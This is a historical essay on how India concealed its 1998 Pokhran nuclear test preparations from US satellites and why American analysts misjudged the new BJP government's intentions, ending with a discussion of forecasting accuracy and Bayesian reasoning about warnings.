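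The protest may have helped to delay Indian testing by almost two and a half years. When a reporter asked whether better intelligence could have averted the 1998 tests too, Jeremiah said that in his personal opinion it could not. If he was right, the United States gained more from the protest than it lost, because the warning it lost in 1998 would not have delayed the tests again, although it would have given officials time to prepare for the aftermath. Fair criticises those officials for never drafting a plan to reassure Pakistan, which tested its own devices on 28 May.

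Gupta and Pabian proposed confronting a suspect government with commercial images to avoid revealing secret ones. In 1995 commercial images had a resolution of 5 to 30 metres, which was enough to show burnt ground and new fences but far too coarse to show a cable. The option has improved since then. Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, followed developments at North Korean, American, Russian and Chinese test sites using commercial images and other open sources.

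The success of 1995 may also have made the 1998 tests harder to predict. India had by 1995 prepared for tests several times without carrying them out, and the National Security Archive suggests that this helped convince American analysts in 1998 that it would hold back again. Jeremiah described activity at Pokhran throughout the 1990s. An analyst looking at the range in April 1998 had to decide whether that month's trucks were unusual, and the earlier false starts made them seem more ordinary.

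### Hiding the preparations of 1998

Vajpayee returned to office on 19 March 1998. The next day he told his scientists to be ready to test but did not commit to testing. On 9 April they told him they could test 30 days after an order, and he asked them to fix a date. The engineers therefore had about seven weeks of preparations to hide. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), which draws partly on a book by the journalist Raj Chengappa, gives these dates.

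Digging deep shafts would have been the hardest preparation to hide, but the army had done it years before the 1998 tests. An officer who took part recalls in Swarajya that his regiment, 113 Engineer, started on two shafts in February 1981 and sank them to more than 600 feet (about 180 metres). The work needed hoisting towers, generators, pumps and explosives, all of which a satellite could photograph. The officers told local villagers that the army wanted a permanent camp and was looking for water. Other regiments maintained the shafts until 1998, when scientists put the two largest devices in them and used abandoned village wells for the smaller ones. Bedi's *250-strong scientific team toiled secretly on project for four years* reports that the team also moved its testing equipment underground after the 1995 episode.

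The army's 58 Engineer Regiment did much of the remaining surface work after dark and returned heavy vehicles to the same parking places by dawn, so that an analyst comparing two days' pictures would think they had never moved. The soldiers shaped sand piles to look like the wind-blown dunes around them. They buried the cables that had attracted so much attention in 1995 and replanted vegetation over them. They also hung camouflage netting over the mouth of at least one shaft. The Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that the netting could have backfired, because a shaft that had stood uncovered for almost two decades would suddenly have looked different.

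Engineers may also have tried to make visible activity seem routine. Live History India, citing Chengappa, describes dummy exercises in which soldiers dug wells, heaped sand around them and set off smoke canisters for the satellites to photograph. Unlike burying a cable, which hides a true sign (denial), these exercises would have supplied false signs (deception) and exploited analysts' earlier false alarms.

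The Indians used code words in case listening stations picked up radio and telephone traffic from the range. They called one shaft "White House" or "Whisky" and another "Taj Mahal" or "Tango". Vajpayee's private secretary, Shakti Sinha, recalled that the army also installed direct telephone lines from the site to the prime minister's house, partly to prevent tapping.

The scientists were a risk because many of them were well known and worked in distant cities. They travelled to Pokhran in small groups under assumed names, changed trains, buses and cars on the way, and did not tell their families where they were going. At the site they wore army uniforms, partly so that a satellite photograph would show only soldiers on an army range. The daughter of Rajagopala Chidambaram, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was to marry on 27 April, and the planners worked around the wedding because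 they thought his absence would alert people.

An informant in the government could still have exposed the plans, but very few people knew enough to do so. India's president did not know, and the planners waited to test until he was due home from a foreign tour to avoid embarrassing him. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says that the defence minister did not know either, while Sinha recalls that the service chiefs and key ministers were briefed in the last few days. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which summarises American newspaper reports, says that the CIA had failed to recruit any spy with information on India's nuclear intentions. India had recently expelled the agency's deputy station chief in New Delhi for trying to recruit the head of Indian counterintelligence.

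Diplomats were the last source that could have given a warning, and Indian officials assured them in about twenty high-level meetings that no test was imminent. Clark argues that India succeeded by combining these methods. American analysts seem to have relied mainly on images for warning, and India had also closed off the other sources that might have made them look harder at those images. Some of the difficulty came from the programme itself rather than from concealment. Jeremiah noted that India had developed it at home rather than deriving it from the American, Russian, Chinese or French programmes, so some of its features were hard to recognise. A programme that buys little abroad also leaves few equipment sales to trace.

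### How much work fits between satellite passes

Indian experts told reporters that the way to hide the preparations was to work while the satellites were elsewhere. A week after the tests, Thomson used published orbits to calculate when five American satellites could have seen Pokhran between 6 and 11 May (*India evaded sypsats?*, 1998). Three carried optical and infrared cameras, and two carried radar. Thomson found about two gaps in coverage a day, each lasting from three to nearly eight hours.

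Most of that unwatched time fell in daylight. The satellites tended to pass between mid-morning and early afternoon, and again between evening and the early hours of the morning, so a crew that worked only after dark could work unobserved for much less time than the longest gaps lasted. The table converts Thomson's figures to Indian time and assumes sunrise at 6 a.m.

| Night | Longest dark period without a satellite | Hours |
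|---|---|---|
| 6–7 May | 1:48 to 4:54 a.m. | 3.1 |
| 7–8 May | 2:13 a.m. to sunrise | 3.8 |
| 8–9 May | 2:38 to 4:33 a.m. | 1.9 |
| 9–10 May | 3:29 a.m. to sunrise | 2.5 |
| 10–11 May | 1:49 to 3:52 a.m. | 2.0 |

The army would not have had time to dig a new shaft in these periods. The army officer says professional shaft-sinking companies average 3 feet a week. If that means working around the clock, it comes to about 5 millimetres an hour. A crew would have deepened a shaft by 2 centimetres on the best of the five nights, and by about 7 over all five. At that average per night, a 600-foot shaft would take some 35 years. The army dug its own shafts faster than the professional average, but even at ten times that rate, a shaft would take more than three years of nightly work.

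A cable trench, by contrast, could be dug and covered in sections, each within a three-hour gap. Suppose that 50 soldiers each dig half a cubic metre of sand an hour, and that the trench is 30 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres deep. In two hours they would open about 330 metres, leaving an hour to lay the cable, fill the trench and replace the plants. The control room was 3.5 kilometres from the shafts, so one line would take ten or eleven nights. That fits easily into a 30-day timetable if the shafts already exist.

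The work on the final night was too long to fit into a single gap between satellite passes. On 10 May the engineers sealed the first shaft at 8:30 p.m., then lowered the thermonuclear device into the second and finished sealing it at about 4 a.m. By Thomson's figures, satellites passed within view six times during those hours. The crew must have stopped for each pass, relied on darkness and the sheds over the shafts to hide the work, or accepted the risk. Darkness gave only partial cover, because radar and infrared cameras can work at night.

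Thomson's calculation covers only the five satellites whose orbits were public, and Thomson suspected that others might fill the gaps in their coverage. It also shows only when a satellite could have photographed Pokhran, not whether its camera was pointed there.

### Which stories to believe

Jeremiah is the best public source on what American intelligence knew, because he had access to the secret record. He confirmed that India had avoided showing the signs it learned about in 1995 and 1996, that few senior Indians knew of the plan, and that India had carried out "an effective denial activity". He did not describe parked vehicles or buried cables.

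The newspaper reports of May 1998 contain more detail but rely heavily on unnamed officials. Indian officials were celebrating, and American officials had a reason to blame the surprise on Indian cunning. Some of what they said was wrong or at least premature. On 12 May an American official told Gertz that the satellites "saw and heard nothing", but within two weeks the *Washington Post* described pictures of bulldozers.

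Most of the vivid details, such as the sculpted sand, come from later Indian recollections. The tellers were participants or people who interviewed them, but they were proud of the operation, and it had become a national legend. Clark's source for the code words is a 2018 DailyO article about a feature film on the tests. The film-makers did not invent the code words, because the Nuclear Weapon Archive had published the same ones in 2001. The night work, netting and covered cables are better supported, because Clark appears to take them from a *New York Times* report of 25 May 1998 and the Indian accounts agree.

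The claim that India timed its tests for the sandstorms is doubtful. Diamond's *India able to evade satellites* reports that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told lawmakers that India had deliberately chosen a season of frequent sandstorms, which would block the view of camera satellites. But the Indian account explains the date without reference to the weather. Thirty days from 10 April was 10 May, when India's president was due back from his tour, and the planners chose the next day. Dust may have helped them, but it would not have blocked the radar satellites.

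The hardest story to assess concerns Chandipur, a missile range on India's east coast, more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. Nine days after the first explosions, Krishnan and Jose reported that India had staged a month of hectic activity there as a diversion. They wrote that crews unloaded heavy equipment that appeared to be for the Agni, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that American analysts followed closely, but was really for the Trishul, a small anti-aircraft missile. Clark accepts this story and treats the diversion as the final step of the deception. He adds that American satellites were reportedly trained on Chandipur and gave Pokhran little or no coverage.

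When a reporter asked Jeremiah about the story, he answered, "I wouldn't give too much credence to that report." Jeremiah had seen the classified evidence, while Clark cites newspapers. An official reviewer might prefer not to admit that India had fooled the agencies so completely, but Jeremiah admitted many other embarrassing things that day.

The known coverage of Pokhran also supports him. An official told Gertz that the agencies had been watching the site "on a fairly regular basis", and Best describes the monitoring as regular but not constant. Satellites photographed Pokhran on 8 May and again on the morning of the test. They could photograph Chandipur without leaving their orbits, so a diversion there could only have competed for camera time and analysts' attention. India may well have staged something at Chandipur, and it may have distracted some analysts, but there is no good evidence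 that it left Pokhran unwatched.

### The pictures of May 1998

A satellite recorded bulldozers near the test site on 8 May, according to the *Washington Post* report that Rediff summarises. This was three days before the explosions, enough time for a telephone call between leaders, but the bulldozers were weak evidence because the army had been moving earth on the range for years. American officials told Diamond that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. As a result, none of the image analysts responsible for India was on alert on the night of Sunday 10 May.

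CBS News, citing the *Post*, reported that a satellite photographed clear signs of an imminent test at about midnight that night, Washington time. This closely matches Thomson's calculations, which put the first camera satellite of the Indian morning in view of Pokhran at 9:38 a.m., or 12:08 a.m. in Washington. The Indians had planned to fire at about 9 a.m., before the satellite arrived, but did not fire until about 3:45 p.m. The delay gave the United States about six hours to use a picture that would otherwise have come too late.

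Reports disagree about who looked at the picture and when. CBS News said that the analysts who followed India's nuclear programme saw it only when they came to work on Monday, after the explosions. In a later *Post* account, an analyst noticed shortly after 3 a.m. that fences were coming down at the site, but nearly five hours passed before experienced officers arrived to review the evidence. By then the devices had exploded, at about 6:14 a.m. Reporters asked Jeremiah whether only one analyst had been on duty. He did not know, but said, "There is one analyst who is regularly assigned to the task."

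Senior officials had no idea anything was happening. In a 2016 memoir from Brookings, Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recalls reading the *New York Times* in his office that Monday morning and skipping a feature article about India. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau was returning from a staff meeting when her deputy stopped her in the corridor.

Even if analysts had read the midnight picture promptly, they would probably not have prevented the test. A warning at 3 a.m. in Washington would have come at 12:30 p.m. in Pokhran, after the engineers had sealed all three devices in their shafts. It would have left a little over three hours to dissuade a prime minister who wanted to test. The 1995 protest had taken several days and included a meeting in New Delhi and a call from the president.

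Looking sooner and more closely at the earlier pictures would have helped more. John Pike, a specialist on intelligence satellites at the Federation of American Scientists, told Diamond that analysts did not always look at every picture. As in 1974, intelligence was collected faster than it was examined. The Independent reported that an unnamed official blamed "complacency". Jeremiah thought that word unfair and said that staff were scarce and had competing duties.

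For his own review, ten analysts and three support staff spent about five days on the Pokhran material, and with hindsight they could begin to piece together signs that something was going on. The one analyst regularly assigned to the site would have needed about ten working weeks to match the ten analysts' work, but India set off the explosions seven and a half weeks after Vajpayee's first instruction.

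## Judging whether a new government means what it says: India in spring 1998

The analyst assigned to Pokhran might have had more help that spring if American officials had taken India's new government at its word. The BJP had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", which meant bringing them into the armed forces. Officials in Washington knew of the promise, but most did not expect the party to act on it soon.

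### Threats and reassurances

For 35 years, the BJP and its predecessor had wanted India to become an open nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. On 18 March 1998, the day before he took office, Vajpayee said he would use all options, "including nuclear options", to protect the country. Chidambaram, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had just told an interviewer that India needed to test. In April Pakistan fired a new missile, the Ghauri, with a range of about 1,500 kilometres. Senator Rod Grams said at a hearing on 13 May that Pakistan had also warned Washington in April about India's intentions (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Crisis in South Asia*, 1998).

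American officials also heard many reassurances. Mainstream Weekly reports that Vajpayee said on 18 March, the same day as his threat, that India would induct nuclear weapons only if necessary, and gave no timetable. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, visited New Delhi in mid-April and asked for a "strategic pause" in testing. According to Fair, Vajpayee told him not to worry, because the government planned to review its defence policy and set up a national security council. The home minister, L.K. Advani, assured Richardson that the BJP knew the difference between "campaign rhetoric and the pragmatic demands of governing". Karl Inderfurth, the State Department's senior official for South Asia, was also on the trip and testified that Indian leaders had promised to "do nothing to surprise us".

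The table sets what Washington knew beside what a handful of people in New Delhi knew.

| Date (1998) | Known in Washington | Known to a few people in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | President Clinton telephones Vajpayee and proposes "a relationship for the 21st century" | Vajpayee tells his scientists to be ready to test |
| 28 March | Vajpayee wins a confidence vote by 275 to 260 | The obstacle that stopped him in 1996 has gone |
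| 6 April | Pakistan fires the Ghauri | |
| 8 or 9 April | | Vajpayee orders the tests |
| 10 April | Vajpayee appoints three people to begin the security review | Scientists check the preparations at Pokhran, and the 30-day countdown starts |
| 13 April | The CIA sees no imminent change in nuclear policy | |
| 14 April | Richardson receives his assurances | |
| 4 May | The defence minister, George Fernandes, says India should think about making nuclear weapons | The tests are a week away |

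The CIA's judgment of 13 April appeared in a paper on the new government's problems and prospects. Richelson, who obtained the paper, points out that it hardly discussed nuclear weapons. Its few comments on them suggested that India was not about to change its policy.

Vajpayee had already decided to test nuclear weapons. Fair dates the decision to 8 April and the Nuclear Weapon Archive to 9 April, while Himal Southasian's *Vote of Overconfidence* places it before the confidence vote of 28 March. These accounts are compatible if Vajpayee approved the tests in March on condition that he won the vote, as Fair believes, and confirmed the order in April.

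### The argument against a test

Jeremiah's remarks to reporters, Fair's interviews with American officials and the CIA paper together suggest that the argument went roughly like this:

1. Parties soften their campaign promises once they are in office.
2. A test would bring sanctions that would cost India more than the test was worth.
3. India had prepared to test before and had always drawn back.
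4. Indian officials said that they had no plan to test.

Therefore India was unlikely to test soon. Someone in Washington could reasonably have believed each of these statements in April 1998, but some had much better support than others.

### Which promises do governments drop?

Governments often drop campaign promises. In February Vajpayee had also declared that a BJP government would take back the part of Kashmir that Pakistan held. He made no attempt to do so that spring, and an analyst who had predicted an invasion from that speech would have been wrong. Vajpayee had also softened his nuclear promise during the campaign, saying that he would wait for a defence review. The manifesto did not mention a test, and India could have put its existing weapons into service without one.

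Vajpayee's reputation also made the promise seem less urgent. Best notes that he was a former foreign minister and that observers considered him a moderate among the BJP's leaders. The CIA's analysts seem to have agreed. In the 13 April paper, as quoted by Rediff, they considered a "BJP without Vajpayee" and doubted whether "a new moderate leader" could attract comparable support. They were apparently worried about losing Vajpayee, who had just ordered the tests.

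The general rule about promises leaves out how hard each one is to keep. Retaking Kashmir would have meant a war, but nuclear testing required an order to a few scientists, because the army had dug the deep shafts years earlier.

Analysts could also have expected caution because the government was a coalition, of 14 parties by Jeremiah's count. But according to Himal Southasian, Vajpayee did not even tell his cabinet about the planned tests, so his partners had little chance to object. The CIA acknowledged in a later paper, which Rediff also quotes, that the BJP had "a history of ignoring its political allies" on high-profile decisions.

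It was also not clear that the coalition partners would have objected. On 28 March, six weeks before the tests, *The Economist* argued that nuclear weapons were popular with Indian voters and might be one of the few policies on which the fractious coalition could agree. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, read the passage aloud to the senators in May. A poll in December 1995 had also found that most Indians approved of testing.

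### What a test would cost, and when

Sanctions were a serious deterrent. The Glenn Amendment required the president to impose sanctions on India after a nuclear test. Inderfurth told the senators that the United States was giving India about $143 million in development aid. American opposition to loans from bodies such as the World Bank could cost India billions of dollars, and limits on bank lending and export credits could cost hundreds of millions more. India also stood to lose a visit by Clinton and the closer relations that Washington had been offering since 1997.

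But officials already had evidence that a South Asian government would put up with sanctions. Pakistan had paid for 28 American F-16 fighters, and the United States had refused to deliver them because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Pakistanis felt they were falling further behind India in conventional arms, yet would not give up the programme to get the aircraft. Inderfurth could have used this example in April, but he gave it two days after India's first explosions, when he concluded that national security concerns often override "even the harshest of sanctions".

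The timing of sanctions mattered as much as their severity. Fair argues that India's scientists believed they would eventually have to test again, because the 1974 explosion had not given them reliable weapon designs. They also thought they were running out of time. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, had opened for signature in 1996. India had not signed it, but Indian officials expected it to come into force around a conference in September 1999, after which a test would bring heavier penalties. Americans who compared testing with never testing saw sanctions as a reason for India to hold back, but Indians who compared testing now with testing later could see them as a reason to hurry.

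American analysts had access to this reasoning. Andrew Koch wrote in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 1996 that India was the country most likely to upset the nuclear status quo in South Asia, because it felt pressure to test before the treaty took effect. The officials whom Fair interviewed in 1999 admitted that India had been agitated about the conference, but they played down its alarm. They had some reason to, since the treaty faced loud opposition in the US Senate and has never come into force. Although India was acting on a mistaken belief about the treaty, the Americans needed to understand that belief to predict what India would do.

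Fair goes further and suggests that a government led by another party might also have tested in 1998. The previous year's events count against this. In October 1997 India's scientists reportedly prepared devices and asked for permission to test. The prime minister, Inder Kumar Gujral, faced the same treaty and deadline, but he refused because he thought a test would damage India's standing. The deadline may explain why the scientists were impatient, but they needed a change of government to get permission.

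### Four prime ministers who drew back

By 1998 Indian leaders had considered a second test at least four times and abandoned the idea each time. Indira Gandhi approved one in 1982 or 1983 and changed her mind within 24 hours, apparently without Washington noticing. Rao decided against testing in 1995. Vajpayee ordered tests during his 13 days in office in 1996 and then withdrew the order. Gujral also decided against testing in 1997.

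Unlike the other leaders in these episodes, Vajpayee was not reluctant to test. He ordered a test almost as soon as he took office in 1996 and cancelled it only because his government was about to fall. That reason no longer applied once he had won the confidence vote of 28 March 1998, and Jeremiah thought the experience of 1996 had made the BJP keen to act quickly this time. The 1996 episode was therefore evidence that Vajpayee would test if he could, and simply counting it with the other retreats overstates the chance of another.

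How serious a mistake this was depends on what American analysts knew. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says that they "undoubtedly" knew about the 1996 order, but it gives no evidence. American intelligence had missed the device in the shaft in spring 1996, but some of the story was in print by the end of 1997. Fair cites a December 1997 report by Mark Hibbs in the trade journal *Nucleonics Week*, alongside Perkovich's later book. Treating 1996 as a precedent for restraint was the analysts' clearest error if they knew of the order. Otherwise, it reflected a gap in their information about the man most likely to become prime minister.

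### What a denial is worth

Governments almost always deny planning a secret test, whether or not they are planning one. A denial should therefore barely change an analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that India is planning a secret test, and believes that a government planning one would deny it 95 percent of the time, while a government not planning one would always deny it. After the denial, the chance is still about 19 percent.

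A denial deserves more weight when a government expects to be caught if it breaks its word. In December 1995 India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said that India had not prepared a test. According to Fair, who follows Perkovich, American officials took this as a sign that Rao had decided not to go ahead. India probably expected American satellites to spot any further work, and a test after such a statement would have badly damaged Rao's credibility. Mukherjee's denial was false, but the Americans were right that India would not go ahead. By 1998 Indian engineers had learned how to hide their work, so India's leaders ran less risk of exposure before the test.

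The assurances of April 1998 were also more qualified than they sounded. John Holum, a senior State Department official, said afterwards that India had promised restraint until it completed its review. Observers found this comforting because such reviews could take years in India. But appointing a three-person task force was easy for Vajpayee and did not prevent him from testing before it finished the review.

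Some of those who gave assurances may have believed them, because few of India's leaders knew of the plan. Fernandes, the defence minister, apparently did not know of it in April. An official who has not heard of a plan can deny it sincerely, and even a diplomat who is good at spotting liars will believe him. Vajpayee did know, because he had ordered the tests less than a week before he reassured Richardson. Officials from several American agencies told Fair that the government had deliberately misled them, and in Vajpayee's case they were surely right. Advani's case is less certain, since Fair lists him only as a possible advocate of testing.

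Pakistan's warnings had a similar weakness. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about them, he replied that Pakistan had been giving them "since about 1974, I think". Constant warnings from a rival give analysts little help in judging when the danger has increased. A warning with a date or a location would have been worth checking, whatever Pakistan's motives, but neither Grams nor Jeremiah said whether Pakistan had provided either.

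### Mirror-imaging

Jeremiah mainly criticized American intelligence officers and policymakers for assuming that "everybody else is going to work like we work", an assumption known as mirror-imaging. Analysts seldom have direct evidence of what a foreign leader is thinking, so they ask what a sensible person would do in the leader's position, and the answer depends on whose idea of "sensible" they use.

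In 1998 Americans asked why India would give up trade, aid and a presidential visit for a test that would not make it safer. In 1999 one State Department official told Fair that he still could not see why India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising". Many Indians thought the test was worth those losses. Arjan Singh, a former head of the air force, told the Los Angeles Times (*India Conducts 3 Underground Nuclear Tests*) that India might suffer in the short term but would gain in self-confidence.

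In June, Jaswant Singh, a close adviser to Vajpayee, explained the government's reasons at a United Nations press conference (*Press Conference by Deputy Chairman of India's Planning Commission*, 1998). He said India had two nuclear-armed neighbours and, unlike much of the world, no nuclear power to protect it, and that it would not accept "a semi-colonial and inferior status". He was defending a decision his government had already made, so his account may be neater than the actual discussions. But the BJP had complained of "nuclear apartheid" since at least the 1996 election, and analysts could have given that resentment more weight.

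Comparing Indian politicians with American ones could sometimes be useful. Senator Joseph Biden told the May hearing that any "plain old politician" could understand why a weak minority government would do something the whole country would rally around. He was speaking after the tests, but *The Economist* had made much the same point in March. The Americans who expected restraint were imagining Vajpayee as a foreign policy official with a relationship to protect. They might have judged him more accurately if they had thought of him as a party leader with a majority of 15 votes.

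### In the analysts' defence

Most outsiders made the same mistake. Phyllis Oakley, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, told a reporter, "We were all wrong." Marshall Bouton, a respected specialist on India, predicted in the May–June 1998 issue of *Foreign Affairs* that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Jeremiah had talked to officials from several other countries who had not expected a test either. The senators had been planning for a month for their 13 May hearing to be about the "booming relationship" between the United States and India.

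This agreement makes it harder to blame the CIA's analysts for incompetence. It is weaker evidence that their reasoning was sound, because many of these people had heard the same reassurances from the same Indian officials. Jeremiah also found sporadic signs that some analysts disagreed, and one State Department official told Fair that the surprise was "tactical, but not strategic", since many colleagues knew that India was keeping the test site ready.

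Best also records that the intelligence agencies said Pakistan was likely to test before it did so in late May. They deserve some credit, although this was a much easier forecast. India had just tested, and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had told Clinton by telephone that he was under tremendous pressure to respond and would not promise restraint. Pakistan faced the same new sanctions as India on top of existing ones, so the agencies had clearly accepted by then that a government might test despite sanctions.

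### A reason to look more closely

The election had made a nuclear test more likely, and analysts could see that without predicting one. The BJP, which had promised to induct nuclear weapons, was replacing a prime minister who had refused to test, and its leader had ordered tests the last time he held office. Even analysts who thought a test improbable could have asked for more pictures of Pokhran and more people to examine them. Jeremiah said that the agencies could have done this when the BJP came to power, even if it meant covering other places less well.

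Watching the range around the clock would have meant less satellite coverage of other places. Woolsey told the senators that no satellite can be in two places at once, and that as director he had expected the number of American reconnaissance satellites to fall by about half during the 1990s. He guessed that constant coverage of the range might have given another day or so of warning, which he thought would have been too little to change Vajpayee's mind.

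American policy also gave the agencies little reason to shift their attention. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told Fair that the United States had no stated goal of preventing an Indian test and that people were more worried about missiles. But a Defense Department official recalled that Richard Celeste, the American ambassador in New Delhi, had warned that India might test again in perhaps a year. India tested sooner than he estimated, but his warning was a good reason to watch Pokhran more closely.

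## Deciding when the evidence justifies a warning

Celeste's guess that India might test in about a year justified a closer look at Pokhran, which would have taken some satellite time and analysts' attention. Telling a president that a test is coming is a more serious step, because a false alarm can damage relations with a government that was not planning a test, and officials who have heard several false alarms are slower to believe the next warning. Before giving such a warning, analysts need some idea of how much to trust such judgments and how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a missed test.

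### How often American estimates were right

A single surprise is poor evidence that an agency judges badly. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The general may have misjudged the odds or been unlucky. The usual solution is to score many judgments together, since generals who see a 70 percent chance of winning should win about 70 percent of those battles.

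*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) compares close to 200 American judgments about other countries' nuclear intentions, from National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966, with what happened. A judgment counted as correct if the estimators thought an event more likely than not and it happened within the period they were considering, usually ten years, or if they thought it unlikely and it did not happen. Close to 80 percent were correct. Miller had to leave out another 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because words such as "could" and "might" made it impossible to mark them wrong.

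The average does not show the sharp improvement after 1958. The figures below come from Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, except the last, which is calculated from the totals there.

| Year of estimate | Testable judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 38.9% |
| 1958 | 25 | 56.0% |
| 1960 | 36 | 91.7% |
| 1961 | 32 | 81.3% |
| 1963 | 27 | 85.2% |
| 1964 and 1966 | 61 | about 87% |

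By Miller's totals, an analyst who always answered that the country would not seek the bomb would have been right 58 percent of the time in 1957–58 and 64 percent of the time from 1960 to 1966. The real estimators were right 49 percent and 87 percent of the time, so in the 1950s they did worse than someone could have done without reading any intelligence. They predicted a move towards nuclear weapons in 32 of their 43 judgments in that period, and 14 of those predictions were right. The false alarms included Belgium, Canada and Sweden. The estimators were also overconfident in 1957–58, when events they presented as certain happened 43 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in the 1960s.

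Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. President Kennedy's interest in proliferation cannot explain the improvement, because the estimates had improved by 1960, before he took office. Spy satellites are not a good explanation either, because the first ones photographed nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel, while much of the improvement concerned American allies in Europe. The agencies had begun to compare old estimates with later events, which gave them a way to learn. The CIA has described nearly 150 such reviews over seven years, with a peak of 28 in 1957. The timing fits Miller's explanation, although the most common subject of the reviews was the Soviet Union.

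The estimators were right in 15 of their 18 judgments about India (83 percent) and one of their three about South Africa (33 percent). One more correct judgment about South Africa would have doubled that score.

### Why a good ten-year record is little help with a test

A 1966 estimate that India would probably explode a nuclear device within ten years would have been right, but a minister reading it would not have known when in that decade to prepare for a test. Miller also scored an estimate from 1974, the year of India's first test, and found 89 percent of its judgments correct. The agencies could therefore get a very high share of their judgments right in the same year that they failed to warn of a test.

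Judgments were less accurate when they were more precise about timing. Miller found that those with a window shorter than ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, after allowing for differences between countries and periods.

The two kinds of warning differ so much because a small monthly risk adds up over years. If the chance of an event is *f* in each month, and the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* months is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to test whether forecasters reason consistently about long periods. A monthly chance of 1 percent comes to 11 percent over a year and 70 percent over ten years, so an analyst can correctly say that a country will probably test this decade and almost certainly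 won't test next month. A 1 percent monthly chance is also close to the "roughly even" odds over several years given in SNIE 31-72.

Tetlock and his colleagues have evidence that specialists can judge the long-term risk. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea did so by 2022. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would score 0 and one who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, though there were only 4 specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. The specialists were good at identifying the countries to worry about, but the shortest forecast period was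 five years, so the study did not test whether they could predict the month.

### Too many alarms or too few?

Researchers disagree about which mistake American agencies usually make. Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy influenced the analysis. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that by 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) also found that most forecasts since the 1940s had been too pessimistic, especially those from experts outside government.

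Later evidence has weakened Montgomery's main example of policy shaping analysis. He argued that American warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened, and that the evidence for an enrichment programme was doubtful. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. North Korea did have a programme, although the earlier warnings may have exaggerated how far the work had got by 2002.

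Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Montgomery and Mount. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, he wrote that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and that among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Montgomery and Mount judged whole programmes, and only in countries thought to have wanted the bomb. Their method leaves out every country that analysts correctly dismissed, which makes the agencies look worse, but it also leaves out false alarms about countries such as Belgium. Bollfrass counted estimates, so a service could score well by correctly reporting "no decision yet" year after year and still miss the one change that mattered. The period matters too, because the estimators of 1957–58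 raised far too many alarms and their successors missed both rounds of India's nuclear tests. Making every estimate more alarming, or every estimate less alarming, would not have corrected both mistakes.

The officials who read warnings have biases of their own. Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. They were "overwhelmingly overconfident" and especially prone to false positives, too often expecting or believing things that were untrue. The study covers national security in general, so it cannot settle the argument about nuclear estimates, but it gives a reason to distrust officials' certainty in either direction.

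Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* found that collecting more intelligence about intentions does not reliably solve the problem. He compared the United States, which could collect the most, with Britain, which had access to much of the American intelligence, and West Germany, which had neither advantage. The test was indirect because the raw reports are still secret, and he had to infer what each service was likely to have known.

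A likely reason, which the political scientist Robert Jervis gives in *Why Intelligence Fails*, is that intentions may exist in only a few people's heads and can change quickly. Candid remarks from Indian ministers who did not know about the 1998 tests would all have been reassuring, so a hundred of them would have been no better evidence than one.

### How much should a quiet test site reassure?

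A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far a satellite picture should change an analyst's mind. Suppose the chance of a test in any month is 1 percent. Suppose also that satellites see suspicious activity at the site in 80 percent of months with a test and in 20 percent of months without one, since soldiers use the range for other things.

In 10,000 such months, 100 would have a test and 9,900 would not. Analysts would see activity in 80 of the months with a test and 1,980 of the months without one, or 2,060 months in all. Only 80 of those 2,060 months would have a test, so seeing activity raises the chance of a test from 1 percent to 3.9 percent. The site would look quiet in the other 7,940 months. A test would occur in 20 of them, so seeing no activity lowers the chance to 0.25 percent.

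Suppose that the army learns to hide its work, as India's did after 1995, and analysts see activity in only 30 percent of the months with a test. The site then looks quiet in 7,990 months, 70 of which include a test. Seeing no activity lowers the estimated chance of a test only to 0.88 percent, barely below the estimate before anyone looked.

A change of government can also alter the starting chance. The table includes a case in which the election of a party that favours testing raises it to 5 percent a month.

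| Starting chance | Army's preparations | Chance after activity | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | In the open | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| 1% | Hidden | 1.5% | 0.88% |
| 5% | In the open | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | Hidden | 7.3% | 4.4% |

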